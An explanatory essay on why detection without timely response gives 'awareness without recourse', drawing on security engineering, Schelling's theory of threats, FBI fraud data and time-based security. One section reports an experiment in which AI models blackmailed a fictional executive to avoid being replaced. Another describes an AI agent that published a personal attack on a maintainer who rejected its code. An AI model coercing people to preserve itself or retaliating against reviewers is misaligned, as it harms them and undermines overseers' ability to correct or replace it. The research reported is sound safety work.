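# Awareness without recourse when defending against a capable adversary

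## What prevention, detection, response and recovery each do

Someone has awareness without recourse when they know they are under attack but can do nothing that would help. Suppose a burglar alarm goes off in a remote house while the owner is away. The burglar needs five minutes, and the nearest police car is half an hour away. The owner watches the burglary on a phone, calls the police and describes exactly what is happening, but the burglar still leaves with the jewellery. The owner learned of the break-in within seconds and was right about it throughout, but this did not change the outcome.

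Security engineers analyse a case like this by dividing defence into functions. *Prevention*, which some writers call protection, stops an attack from succeeding or slows it down. The house has locks, window bars and a safe for this. *Detection* is learning that someone is attempting, is carrying out or has finished an attack. *Response* is what the defender does after detection to interrupt the attack or limit its damage, which here means the police car. *Recovery* restores what the attack damaged or took. A locksmith mends the door, and with luck the police find the jewellery. The remote house has weak prevention, very good detection and a response that arrives about twenty-five minutes late.

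*Recourse* is broader than any one of these functions. It includes any action the victim can take, alone or through others, that would stop, reduce, reverse or compensate for the harm. An owner with theft insurance has some recourse even if the police can't arrive in time, because the insurer pays for part of the loss. An owner has no recourse if they have no insurance, no neighbours and no prospect of recovering the jewellery.

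Detection does not stop a theft if the thief can escape before anyone responds. In *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), Ross Anderson imagines a gallery owner who glues a fibre-optic cable to the back of a Picasso. The cable sets off an alarm if it is stretched by even a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A professional thief comes in as a visitor, hides in a cupboard until the gallery is empty, then takes the painting and runs out through the fire exit. The alarm sounds, but he is on his motorbike in less than a minute and the police arrive after twelve minutes. A more sensitive cable would not have helped, because detection was the only part of the defence that worked. Anderson advises asking of each site whether its bigger problem is detection, delay or response. At a site holding material for a nuclear weapon, he expects the guards to detect almost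 any attack, and the hard part is delaying the attackers until the Marines arrive.

### How computer security came to separate the functions

In a talk reported by IT World Canada, the consultant Winn Schwartau traced computer security's classic models to military work of the 1970s and 1980s, and that work to the walls of ancient cities. He calls the approach "fortress mentality", the idea that high enough walls will keep attackers out.

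Researchers had doubts about prevention early on. In a report on a prototype intrusion detector, a team at the research institute SRI took newspaper accounts of break-ins as proof that access controls (the rules on who may use which files and systems) do not reliably stop outsiders or dishonest insiders. The team also judged that finding and fixing every flaw was not technically feasible. According to a timeline from the publisher Pearson, Dorothy Denning published the field's founding paper, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, in 1986, and three years later a student at the University of California, Davis, designed a monitor that looked for anomalies in network traffic.

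Commercial security products were slow to address response. Bruce Schneier (2014), in *The Future of Incident Response*, describes security as a combination of protection, detection and response. In the 1990s the industry sold products that kept attackers out. By 2000 many detection products were on sale, and response became the focus in the 2010s. Schneier gives three reasons for this shift. Companies had handed data and networks to outside providers and could no longer see everything they depended on. Attackers had become more sophisticated, and some worked for states. Companies also kept spending too little on protection and detection, which left more to response.

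Schneier came to security from cryptography, where the habit is to list the threats and block each one. He recalls in *A Personal Message from the Author* that two-thirds of the way through writing his book *Secrets and Lies*, he found he had no hope to offer the reader. He hid the manuscript for more than a year and could finish it only after deciding, in April 1999, that detection and response were just as important as prevention.

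Schneier's chronology is slightly less reliable because he had a commercial interest in it. Around 2001 he was running Counterpane, a firm that monitored its clients' networks, and when he wrote his 2014 article he was chief technology officer of a company that sold incident response. His dates describe what vendors were selling. His reasoning is more credible, since the SRI researchers had reached much the same view of prevention with no such product to sell.

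The most widely used version of the scheme today comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Cybersecurity Framework appeared in 2014 with five functions, as Expert Insights' *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* recounts, and NIST (2024) added a sixth in version 2.0:

- Govern: set the organisation's strategy and policy, and settle who has which responsibilities and authority.
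- Identify: understand what the organisation owns, whom it depends on and what risks follow.
- Protect: use safeguards that make harmful events less likely or less damaging.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on a detected incident and contain its effects.
- Recover: restore the assets and operations that the incident affected.

NIST wants organisations to govern, identify, protect and detect continuously, and to keep response and recovery ready at all times, so the order of the list is not a sequence. It puts staff awareness and training under Protect, next to access control, which makes an alert employee one safeguard among several. NIST's *incident response* (2024) page groups Detect, Respond and Recover as the life cycle of a single incident and treats Govern, Identify and Protect as preparation. On the same page, NIST gives the growing number of damaging incidents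 with long recovery periods as one reason for revising its guidance, which it has since finalised (NIST, 2025).

Earlier frameworks did not always separate recovery from response. The *Protecting Systems Task Force Report on Enhancing the Nation's Network Security Efforts* (2000), from the US President's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC), used four components: prevention, detection, response and mitigation. It counted restoring a network to full capacity as part of response. Mitigation meant making an intrusion less severe, for instance by having a spare system to switch to. Schneier's *Beyond Fear* (2003) also lists recovery as one kind of response, along with action against the attacker, limiting the damage, forensic analysis and counterattack. NIST's separation of the two is more useful for thinking about victims, because a bank can respond to fraud by freezing the fraudster's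 account and the customer may still never get the money back.

### Why engineers stopped relying on prevention alone

The defender has to cover every way in, because the attacker needs only one. Schneier puts this first among the attacker's advantages in *Network Security. Its Not About the Technology*, a column for the magazine *CIO*. The second is complexity, which he thinks has made modern networks impossible, not just difficult, to secure properly.

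Products were still shipping with buffer overflows some thirty years after specialists had begun discussing them. A buffer overflow happens when a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to make the machine run their own instructions. *The Process of Security* (Schneier, 2000) notes that specialists were discussing these flaws in the 1960s and that a famous worm exploited one in 1988. Yet buffer overflows accounted for more than two-thirds of the security advisories that CERT, a US centre for computer emergencies, issued in 1998.

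Even where near-perfect prevention is possible, people may not want it. Schneier (2001), in *Protecting Privacy and Liberty*, gives the example of securing a room. Turning it into a vault would be expensive, would still not make it impregnable and would make it unusable as a room. Posting a guard to check everyone who enters costs more than locks and alarms, invades privacy and is the easiest defence to defeat. Schneier prefers locks on the door, bars on the windows and alarms on everything, because each measure still protects the room when another fails. The equivalent of the vault for a computer is to unplug it from every network, which, as Schwartau observes in *Cyber Defense Magazine*, defeats the purpose of having networks.

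People get through physical barriers if left alone for long enough. According to Anderson, a sledgehammer opens a cavity brick wall in under a minute, and a fire crew with a modern angle grinder can get into a typical bank vault in two minutes, though the vault is certified to resist for ten. Engineers therefore rate a wall or a safe by how long it holds, and that rating is worth little unless somebody comes within that time. Schwartau recalls in Times Higher Education how he applied the same idea to networks, where prevention has to last longer than detection and reaction take together.

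Prevention is still worth paying for. Schneier grants in the same 2001 article that preventive measures help a great deal against "script kiddies", people who run attack programs that others wrote, though they fail against smart attackers. The NSTAC task force expected to conclude that the government was putting too much effort into detection. The evidence it gathered, most of it from industry, did not support this, and it declined to recommend a single mix of measures for all networks.

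The engineers did agree that the functions do different jobs. Prevention, such as a lock, works even when the defender is unaware of an attack. Detection changes only what the defender knows. Response changes what the attacker can keep doing, and it can't begin until somebody has detected something. Recovery changes what the victim has left afterwards. Spending more on one of these does not fill a gap in another. In October 2000 Microsoft's administrators noticed twenty new accounts appearing on a server, went back through the records and found that an intruder had entered the corporate network weeks earlier. They could reconstruct how he had got in and what he had done, but it was too late to stop him from doing it. In his *CIO* column, Schneier gives this as the reason to have people watch such records in real time.

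Schneier titled a chapter of *Beyond Fear* "Detection Is Useless Without Response". This is close to true by definition, because his categories of response cover almost anything a person might do with a warning, including studying it afterwards. If response means only interrupting an attack or limiting its damage, the title is a slight overstatement, since the owner of the remote house can still use the alarm's record to support an insurance claim. This is a reason to keep *recourse* as a separate word for everything a victim can do.

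The functions can also strengthen one another. Lojack is a radio tag hidden in a car that lets police find the car after a theft. Anderson cites a study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt of towns where many cars carried the tag. Police there caught thieves quickly, and the workshops that broke up stolen cars closed down. A motorist paid about $100 a year for the tag, and other people gained about $1,500 from the fall in crime. The tag doesn't stop a thief from driving off, but it reduced theft because police acted on the signal. Without that response, it would have had the same weakness as the alarm in the remote house.

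### Attacks on beliefs and attacks on the world

An attacker can harm people by changing what they believe or by changing the world around them. Bruno's motorbike theft only changed the world. He moved a painting, and nobody who responded to the alarm was deceived. Anderson also describes a version that depends on the guards believing something untrue. Bruno waits for a stormy night, sets off the alarm and hides in the bushes. The guards come out and find nothing. Half an hour later he sets it off again. The sensors have worked correctly both times, but the guards assume this is another false alarm and stay inside, and he walks in.

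Many real attacks combine deception with methods that work even when the victim is suspicious. In 2015 a gang drilled through twenty inches of concrete at a safe deposit company in Hatton Garden, London, and took £14 million in diamonds. The ringleader had posed as a telephone engineer to tamper with the security system. He then used a jammer to block the alarm signal, which scepticism could not have prevented.

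This mixture is typical of a *capable adversary*, an opponent who plans, adapts to the defence and picks its weakest point. Schneier contrasts such an opponent with the random faults that safety engineers prepare for, since an intelligent attacker forces a failure at the time and in the way that best suits the attack. NIST's glossary defines a related term, *advanced persistent threat*, as an adversary with great expertise and resources who pursues the same goals over a long period, adapts to the defender's resistance, and uses cyber, physical and deceptive means. If the defender blocks deception, such an adversary can try another of these means.

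How capable an attacker is depends on the defence they face. Anderson borrows a scale from a US Army expert that runs from Derek, a 19-year-old addict looking for something to sell, up to Abdurrahman, who leads a dozen trained agents with state backing. Banks tend to design their physical defences against Bruno, who is one step below Abdurrahman. *A Motivated, Funded, Skilled Hacker Will Always Get In* reports Schneier's claim at a 2014 conference that an attacker with enough motivation, money and skill always gets in. "Always" is a slogan that no survey of attacks could establish, but a defender who plans on that assumption will at least have something ready for after a break-in.

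*Epistemic integrity*, the corresponding strength in matters of belief, means forming beliefs by evidence and sound reasoning, so that an adversary cannot plant false ones. An essay by Carl Sohmer in UC Irvine's *graduate seminar series* discusses similar virtues described by philosophers, including Susan Haack's account of intellectual integrity as a motivation driven by truth and Greg Scherkoske's account of it as maintaining and revising one's beliefs responsibly. Some writers on AI apply the term to machines. In *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), it concerns whether an AI system leaves its users able to judge what is known, how well the evidence supports it and how confident to be. The threat is much the same in either use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out values for AI models that treat evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument as legitimate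 ways to influence people, and reject emotional manipulation and the exploitation of cognitive biases. A person with epistemic integrity responds to evidence and argument and resists manipulation.

The owner of the remote house had as much epistemic integrity as anyone could ask for, but still lost the jewellery. The guards who stayed indoors on the stormy night might have saved the painting if they had doubted what Bruno wanted them to believe. These cases raise the questions of what sound judgement secures for someone facing a capable adversary, and what else that person needs.

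## Work out which harms accurate beliefs can stop

On the stormy night, Bruno needed the guards to make a mistake. The burglar at the remote house needed nothing from the owner. How far sound judgement protects someone depends mostly on this difference, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Epistemic integrity governs what a person believes.
2. Harm depends on what happens to a person's interests, such as their money, health, reputation or freedom.
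3. A true belief protects those interests only if it changes what somebody does.
4. Some attacks succeed only if the victim acts on a false belief. Someone with epistemic integrity doesn't hold the false belief, so these attacks fail.
5. Other attacks succeed whatever the victim believes, and a few succeed because the victim believes something true.
6. Therefore epistemic integrity by itself blocks only attacks that need the victim's mistaken cooperation. Against all others it secures detection at most.

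Accurate beliefs can stop harms that depend on the victim cooperating by mistake. A customer who reads out a password to a caller posing as the bank would have hung up if they had known who was calling. A customer who hands a wallet to an armed robber also cooperates, but already understands the situation and is probably making the best choice available.

The words "by itself" also matter. Noticing a strange payment lets a customer call the bank, but the customer still loses the money if the bank won't cancel the payment.

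The conclusion says "at most" because people can reason only from the evidence they have. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why this can leave even a perfect reasoner in the dark:

*odds of an attack after seeing the evidence = odds before × (probability of that evidence if there is an attack ÷ probability of that evidence if there is none)*

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an intruder is reading their email. A careful intruder leaves the account looking exactly as it would have looked anyway, so the right estimate is still 20% however long the owner studies the account. An owner who became certain of the intrusion would be correct only by luck. Evidence can also go unexamined, as the traces of Microsoft's intruder did for weeks.

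Step 4 somewhat overstates how well the victim can avoid being deceived, because an attacker who controls the evidence can lead even a careful reasoner to a false conclusion. After the first false alarm, Bruno's guards had some reason to expect another. Real people only approach complete epistemic integrity, and even someone who reached it would remain exposed to most kinds of attack.

### Six routes to harm

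True beliefs on the victim's part make a different amount of difference depending on how the attacker goes about it.

| Route | What the attacker needs from the victim | What the victim's true beliefs do |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the victim | An act based on a false belief | Stop the attack, if they come before the act |
| Threatening the victim | Compliance | Stop a bluff; reveal a real threat without stopping it |
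| Deceiving third parties | Nothing | Reveal the attack, often only afterwards |
| Taking over systems the victim depends on | Often nothing | Reveal an attack that shows; do neither if the intruder stays hidden |
| Removing the victim's options | Nothing | Usually reveal the attack, sometimes after the last option has gone |
| Direct force | Nothing | Reveal the attack, or do neither if it comes as a surprise |

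Deception accounts for most of the money that Americans report losing online. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* covers just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $20.9 billion. Five kinds of fraud make up about $15.6 billion, or roughly three-quarters of this: investment fraud, fraudulent business email, fake technical support, romance scams and impersonation of officials. All five work by deceiving whoever sends the money. This is strong evidence for epistemic integrity, since people who never fell for such tricks would keep most of what they now lose. In business email fraud, though, avoiding the loss often depends on someone else's judgement, because criminals deceive an employee and the employer pays.

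Complaint figures also understate the other routes. In 2025 the FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. It recorded losses of only $32 million, but that sum normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and some organisations report no loss at all. People who have not noticed an attack file no complaint. Ransomware victims find out because the attacker has to ask for the money, but someone who quietly copies the same files has no reason to tell them.

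Many attacks depend on deceiving the victim only at the start. In an account takeover, a criminal gains control of someone's bank account, often by posing as the bank's support staff. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of this kind in 2025, with losses of $360 million. A customer who knew the caller was an impostor would stop the attack during the phone call. Once the criminal controls the account, fifty or more transfers can go out at the same time to accounts at several banks, even if the customer understands what is happening.

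An attacker who deceives third parties can harm a victim who has made no mistake. When an identity thief borrows in someone else's name, the lender holds the false belief. In 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a Python library for drawing graphs, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent published a personal attack on him, trying to shame him into accepting the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These comments appeared mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post, and less where commenters had read his account or the full discussion. He doesn't think those readers were foolish, because the post was well written and checking every claim one reads is far too much work.

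Shambaugh says in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he was never afraid, because he had the technical background to know what the agent could and could not do. Accurate beliefs spared him the fear but could not change what strangers thought of him. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from him that an AI system had made up, as the site later admitted. Shambaugh could not tell at first whether a person had told the agent to write the attack, but the AI Incident Database lists a later post in which the agent's operator came forward. Shambaugh's estimate of a quarter is rough because it covers only comments he happened to see. Still, it shows that a victim can understand an attack completely while its effect depends on what other people believe.

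Removing someone's options and using force against them often go together. According to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, and they use trafficked people as forced labour. An investor who learned the truth could stop sending money, but a trafficked worker can know that the operation is a scam and a crime against them and still be unable to leave. Force depends so little on what its victim believes that some writers expect a sufficiently capable AI system could win a conflict without persuading anyone.

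### Why a true belief can make a threat work

Clear thinking protects people least against coercion, because a real threat works by giving its victim accurate information. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes the simplest kind of threat as a communication of one's own incentives. A country that threatens to fight if attacked is truthfully telling its neighbour what will follow an invasion.

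Many threats are harder to make believable because the threatener would gain nothing by carrying them out. A blackmailer who publishes the secret loses their only leverage and may go to prison. Schelling's solution is for the threatener to commit by changing their own incentives in advance, so that they would carry out the threat, and making sure the victim can see this. They might stake their reputation on it, or hand it to an agent who earns a salary for carrying it out and suffers none of the further harm. Schelling also observes that true claims are easier to prove than false ones, so the surest way to convince a victim is to make the threat true. A sceptical victim who checks the facts will then find that the threat is real.

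Suppose a blackmailer demands 1,000 to keep quiet about something whose exposure would cost the victim 10,000, and would stay silent if paid. Paying is cheaper for the victim whenever the chance of exposure after a refusal is above 10%. If the blackmailer is bluffing, that chance is close to zero, and a victim who works this out refuses and loses nothing. If the blackmailer is firmly committed to carrying out the threat, the chance is close to one. A victim who works that out pays 1,000, and one who wrongly thinks it a bluff loses 10,000. Accurate beliefs reduce the loss in the second case, but the blackmailer still gets the money.

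Real blackmailers often don't keep their word. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Criminals who have one picture commonly use it to demand more. Some start by claiming to have a picture, and a target who knows that none exists can call the bluff. When the picture is real, the FBI finds that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from asking for help. The victim may be right about how exposure would feel, which makes the threat stronger.

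Knowing less can be an advantage. Schelling points out that a threat and the commitment behind it must both reach the victim, so someone who can't receive messages may deter the threat altogether. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom without some way to contact the family, and a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Schelling makes the "perhaps impractical suggestion" of a law that would immediately confine all of a kidnapped person's friends and relatives so that no one could negotiate. Real ignorance or stubbornness may work better than pretending, because it is more convincing. On this account, a reputation for always responding to evidence makes a person a fairly good target for threats.

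Being unreachable protects the victim only if the threatener finds out before committing to the threat. A threatener who has already committed will carry out the threat because nobody is there to give in, and both sides will lose.

Schelling's other defences change what the victim can do without changing what they believe. A time lock on a bank vault means that threatening the manager won't open it. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. A secret ballot stops voters from proving how they voted, so nobody can enforce a threat about it. If a police officer writes a car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver, the driver can no longer frighten the officer into tearing up the ticket. In each case the victim is safer because they have less authority. A time lock would be a poor defence against an intruder already inside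 the vault, because the manager couldn't open the door to reach them.

### An experiment in which AI models used blackmail

A 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic clearly shows coercion by truthful message, though in a fictional setting. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that the researchers tested 16 models from several developers, placing each in an invented company where it could read and send email. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the study, the model's mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then found emails revealing that the company was adopting a global outlook, that an executive was about to replace the model, and that this executive was hiding an extramarital affair. To rule out milder options, the researchers told the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and would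 not change their minds.

The researchers counted a run as blackmail only if a judging model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified the response as attempted blackmail and an automatic text search found the right email address and threatening words. All 16 models blackmailed the executive in at least some runs. The rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong. Grok 3 Beta called it "risky and unethical" but went ahead because it might be the most effective way to force a delay.

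The executive in this story has no false beliefs for the model to exploit. The affair is real, the email states the threat plainly, and the model can carry it out. Better judgement would not give him a way out. He would be safer if he had already told his wife, if a colleague could switch off the model for him, or if he had replaced it before it could write to him. Schelling considers that last option, acting before the other side can make its threat, the best defence. The experiment measured whether models would send the threat, not whether a real executive would give in.

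Its high rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. Nolan quotes the researchers as saying that they forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real deployments usually offer other options. *Good Models, Bad Choices* reports that the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception, when the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model has blackmailed in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5. The result is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because the developers had trained both on scenarios resembling the test, according to a longer account of the work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. The models that never had this training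 and did not blackmail provide better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues wrote training conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These looked much less like the test, but a small set of them reduced misbehaviour as much as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size. Anthropic still says its audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action on its own.

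Models can still resort to blackmail. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers ran the same scenario on a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained for their experiment, and it resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. When they added a statement that the situation was real, the count was 8, 13 or 20 out of 120, depending on where they put the statement in the prompt. They did not consider this a clear change.

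Better-trained models are a convenient form of prevention for the executive. He doesn't have to notice anything, because the attacker no longer attacks.

### What a warning is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of being aware of something as the expected loss under the best policy without that information, minus the expected loss under the best policy with it.

Take an account that faces a 0.2 probability of attack. A successful attack costs 100. Locking the account costs 5 and cuts the loss from an attack to 20. Without any warning, the owner has two policies to choose from:

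- Never lock: 0.2 × 100 = 20.
- Always lock: 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9.

Always locking is better, so the owner expects to lose 9. With a perfect warning, which comes before every attack and at no other time, the owner locks only when it comes and expects to lose 0.2 × (5 + 20) = 5. The warning is worth 9 − 5 = 4.

Everything depends on how much the lock helps. The next table changes only the loss that remains after locking.

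| Loss if attacked after locking | Best expected cost without warning | Expected cost with perfect warning | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 75 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 90 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The bottom row shows awareness without recourse. The owner knows about every attack in advance, with certainty, but is no better off because locking does not reduce the loss. "Locking" can stand for any action the owner might take, including claiming on insurance, so the warning is worthless only when it improves none of the owner's choices.

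In the top row, the owner's expected loss from attacks, excluding the cost of locking, is 0.2 × 20 = 4 with or without the warning. The lock provides all the protection, and the warning only saves the owner the 5 that locking costs on the 80% of occasions when no attack comes. A warning adds protection when the response is too expensive to use all the time. If locking cost 30, an owner without a warning would never lock and would expect to lose 20. A perfect warning would reduce the expected cost to 0.2 × (30 + 20) = 10.

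In this model, a free warning is never worth less than zero because the owner can always ignore it. Schelling's examples break this rule because the adversary reacts to what the victim knows. A family that can receive a kidnapper's message is worth threatening, and it can't avoid the threat by promising to ignore the message unless the kidnapper believes the promise beforehand. The calculation works when the probability of attack stays fixed at 0.2, but the ability to receive certain kinds of message can raise that probability if the opponent is watching the defender.

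### Where awareness does protect people

Awareness can still limit a victim's losses in cryptocurrency investment fraud, because each payment needs a new decision by the victim. In the scams the FBI describes, a stranger contacts the target online and leads them to a fake trading platform that shows false profits. The scammers offer loans so that the victim can invest more, then charge invented taxes and fees when the victim tries to withdraw money. Some victims then meet a second fraudster who offers to recover the loss. A victim who learns the truth partway through can keep whatever they have not yet sent.

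Since January 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has tried to tell victims while the scam is still going on. TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* describes how agents look for victims using social media and public records of cryptocurrency transactions, then phone them. In 2025 the FBI notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom had not known they were being scammed. It estimates that this saved them $225.9 million, or about $60,000 each. One victim was about to cash out $750,000 from a retirement account, and another was about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

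The FBI does not explain how it estimated the total. Any such figure depends on a guess about what the victims would have sent if nobody had called. Some would have run out of money or become suspicious anyway, which would make the estimate too high. The agency also counts reversed wire transfers among the losses it prevented, so the phone calls may not account for the whole amount. But even if the true saving were a small fraction of the estimate, the individual cases are strong evidence that awareness protected people here.

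This fits the argument, because the scam needs the victim's mistaken cooperation again and again. But the victims' own judgement had given them little protection. Most learned the truth from someone else, and a phone call usually couldn't recover the money they had already sent. One woman, who told WMAR that she had invested perhaps more than $3 million, thought the FBI's warning email was itself a scam. Her suspicion was understandable, because criminals so often pose as officials. FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* adds that some victims keep dealing with the scammers even after reporting them. Knowing the truth could protect these victims only by changing what they do, and it doesn't. The truth can also be very hard to bear, and the FBI referred 38 of the victims in 2025 to a specialist for suicide intervention.

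Awareness that comes before an attack can do more, because the defender can still take preventive measures. In the account example, an owner who wrongly thinks there is no risk never locks the account and loses 20 on average. An owner who knows only that the risk is 0.2 always locks it and loses 9 on average. That general knowledge reduces the average loss by 11, nearly three times the further reduction from the perfect warning. Most of Schelling's defences against threats also require early awareness, since they have to be in place before the threatener commits.

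Foresight requires evidence about attacks the defender has not yet suffered, which usually means learning from other people's losses. To act on it, the defender also needs a measure that works, the money and time to put it in place, and the authority to do so. Against ransomware, the FBI recommends keeping offline backups that nobody can alter or delete, and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely between the parts. A clerk may foresee an attack but have no power to order either measure. If good judgement leads managers to order both, the company's protection comes from the backups and the divided network.

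Sound judgement includes choosing well as well as believing truly, and good choices reduce many losses, as when the robbery victim hands over the wallet instead of fighting. But a person can only choose among the actions available. The worker in the scam compound may choose as wisely as anyone could and still have no way to leave.

Sharing what one knows can make new actions available, and this is the most promising way for awareness to become power. In Operation Level Up, the FBI uses complaints from earlier victims to help find people whom scammers are still deceiving. Someone who reports a fraud may save a stranger's money even if they never recover their own. Schelling notes that publicity may also prevent someone from effectively making a threat that works only in secret. A blackmailer who needs to stay anonymous is vulnerable to this if the victim can bear to speak.

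For this to work, other people have to receive the evidence and believe it, which was Shambaugh's difficulty. Together they must be able to affect the outcome in a way the victim can't alone, such as by arresting someone, closing an account or refusing to work. Each must also have some confidence that enough others will act, particularly if acting alone would harm or endanger them. A capable adversary can attack any of these conditions, for instance by isolating the victim or discrediting them in advance. Schelling borrows the journalist Walter Lippmann's image of the plate-glass window that helps protect a jewellery shop. Anyone can break the glass, but doing so causes an uproar, which helps only if somebody responds in time.

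## Check whether a warning leaves enough time to act

Whether anybody can respond to the breaking glass in time depends on three durations. *Protection time* (P) is how long the defences delay an attacker before the harm happens. *Detection time* (D) is how long the defender takes to notice the attack, and *reaction time* (R) is how long the defender then takes to stop it. Start a clock when the attack begins. The harm happens at P, the defender notices at D, and the response takes effect at D + R. The response therefore comes in time only if:

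*P > D + R*

Schwartau built a method on this condition and calls it time-based security. Even if a perfect alarm reduced D to zero, P would still have to be greater than R, so a better alarm could not have saved the jewellery in the remote house.

Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. One hammer blow gets the robbers in, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second, then takes 20 seconds to dial the police. They take 20 seconds to check that the call looks real and another 20 to send a car, which arrives one to four minutes later. The robbers plan on the fastest drive and allow themselves two minutes. With that drive time, D + R is 121 seconds, so the condition fails.

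When a warning leaves too little time to act, it is useful to work out how long the attacker has, which Schwartau calls *exposure time* (E). With no protection at all, E = D + R, or 121 seconds for the shop. If the defences hold for a while but not long enough, E = D + R − P. Suppose the robbers can grab £1,000 worth of jewellery a second. The plain window exposes the shop to a loss of £121,000, and a toughened one that holds for a minute reduces this to £61,000. A shopkeeper can compare that saving with the price of the glass, even though neither window keeps the robbers out.

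Shortening the exposure works for harm that builds up steadily. But if the shop's only valuable item is one famous diamond, the robbers need only a few seconds, and cutting the exposure from two minutes to one achieves nothing. The same is true of a secret, which a thief needs to copy only once.

P also depends on which harm the defender wants to stop. Schwartau points out that during the Cold War the United States would have had roughly 18 to 22 minutes to launch its missiles after a Soviet attack began. That was long enough to fire them before they were destroyed on the ground, and so to threaten retaliation, but firing them would not have saved the people in the target cities.

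### Only delay after detection counts

Engineers who protect buildings use the same condition, rearranged as P − D > R, which means the delay that remains after detection must be longer than the reaction time. A US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, describes a "time race" between intruder and guards that begins when a sensor goes off. On this view, the purpose of a barrier is to slow the intruder after that moment. An outer wall with no sensor may take an hour to cut through without giving the guards any more time to respond, because they haven't been alerted yet.

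For example, a site might have three barriers that each delay an intruder by two minutes, and guards who need five minutes to arrive. Each barrier has a sensor that, if it works, goes off when the intruder starts on that barrier.

| Where the guards first learn of the intruder | Delay remaining | When the guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| First barrier | 6 minutes | 1 minute early |
| Second barrier | 4 minutes | 1 minute late |
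| Third barrier | 2 minutes | 3 minutes late |

Suppose the sensor at the first barrier detects only half of all intruders. Of 100 attempts, the guards interrupt 50. The owner then adds a sensor at the second barrier that detects 90% of those who reach it undetected. It detects 45 of the remaining 50, but the guards arrive a minute late each time. The site now detects 95% of intruders, but the guards still interrupt only 50%.

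The second sensor would become valuable if the guards could arrive in three and a half minutes, because they would then interrupt 95 of the 100 intruders. Adding a fourth two-minute barrier after the second sensor would have the same effect, but adding it before the first sensor would make no difference.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), course notes from a US laboratory that trains people to protect nuclear sites, defines the *critical detection point* as the last sensor on a route that still leaves the guards enough time to interrupt the intruder. The probability of interruption is the probability of detecting the intruder at or before that point, so later sensors don't increase it.

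The rule is this strict only because it treats the times as fixed. Sandia's notes also describe a program called EASI that lets them vary around an average. If the guards take five minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one minute and a bell-shaped spread, they will arrive within six minutes about 84% of the time and within four minutes about 16% of the time. Of 100 intruders, they would then interrupt about 42 detected by the first sensor and 7 detected by the second. The second sensor therefore helps, but much less than you'd expect from its 90% detection rate.

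Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight, so Sandia multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards then gain control. If they win 80% of the time, the site with fixed times and a 50% chance of interruption stops 40 intruders in 100. The course slides describe estimating the two numbers separately as a "now-discredited" method. The course keeps it because simulating whole attacks takes too long to teach.

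An intelligent intruder also chooses the route, so the IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, 2025 guidance from the UN's nuclear agency, rates a site by the route with the lowest probability of interruption. A site that would interrupt 95% of intruders at the gate and 20% on the roof rates 20%. The IAEA counts detection as complete only when someone has worked out what caused the alarm, so time spent on false alarms leaves less time for guards to respond. It also notes that a detailed simulation is unnecessary if a simple calculation shows that the guards cannot arrive in time.

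### Flight ET-702

On 17 February 2014, a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 767 flying from Addis Ababa to Rome. According to PBS's *Co-pilot hijacks Ethiopian Airlines flight, diverts course to Geneva* (2014), he locked himself in the cockpit when the captain went to the toilet and sent a coded signal that he had hijacked the plane. The signal made the hijacking very easy to detect. According to The Aviationist (2014), two Italian Typhoon fighters took off within the standard 15 minutes and met the airliner off Sicily, and French jets later escorted it.

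No Swiss jets joined them, because the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning and the Swiss air force worked only on weekdays, from 8 to 12 and from 1:30 to 5. Those hours cover about 22% of the week. The Washington Times (2014) reports that Switzerland did monitor its airspace around the clock, and quotes an air force spokesman explaining that there is a budget and one has to set priorities. For the other 78% of the week, the country could detect aircraft but had no fighters of its own on alert.

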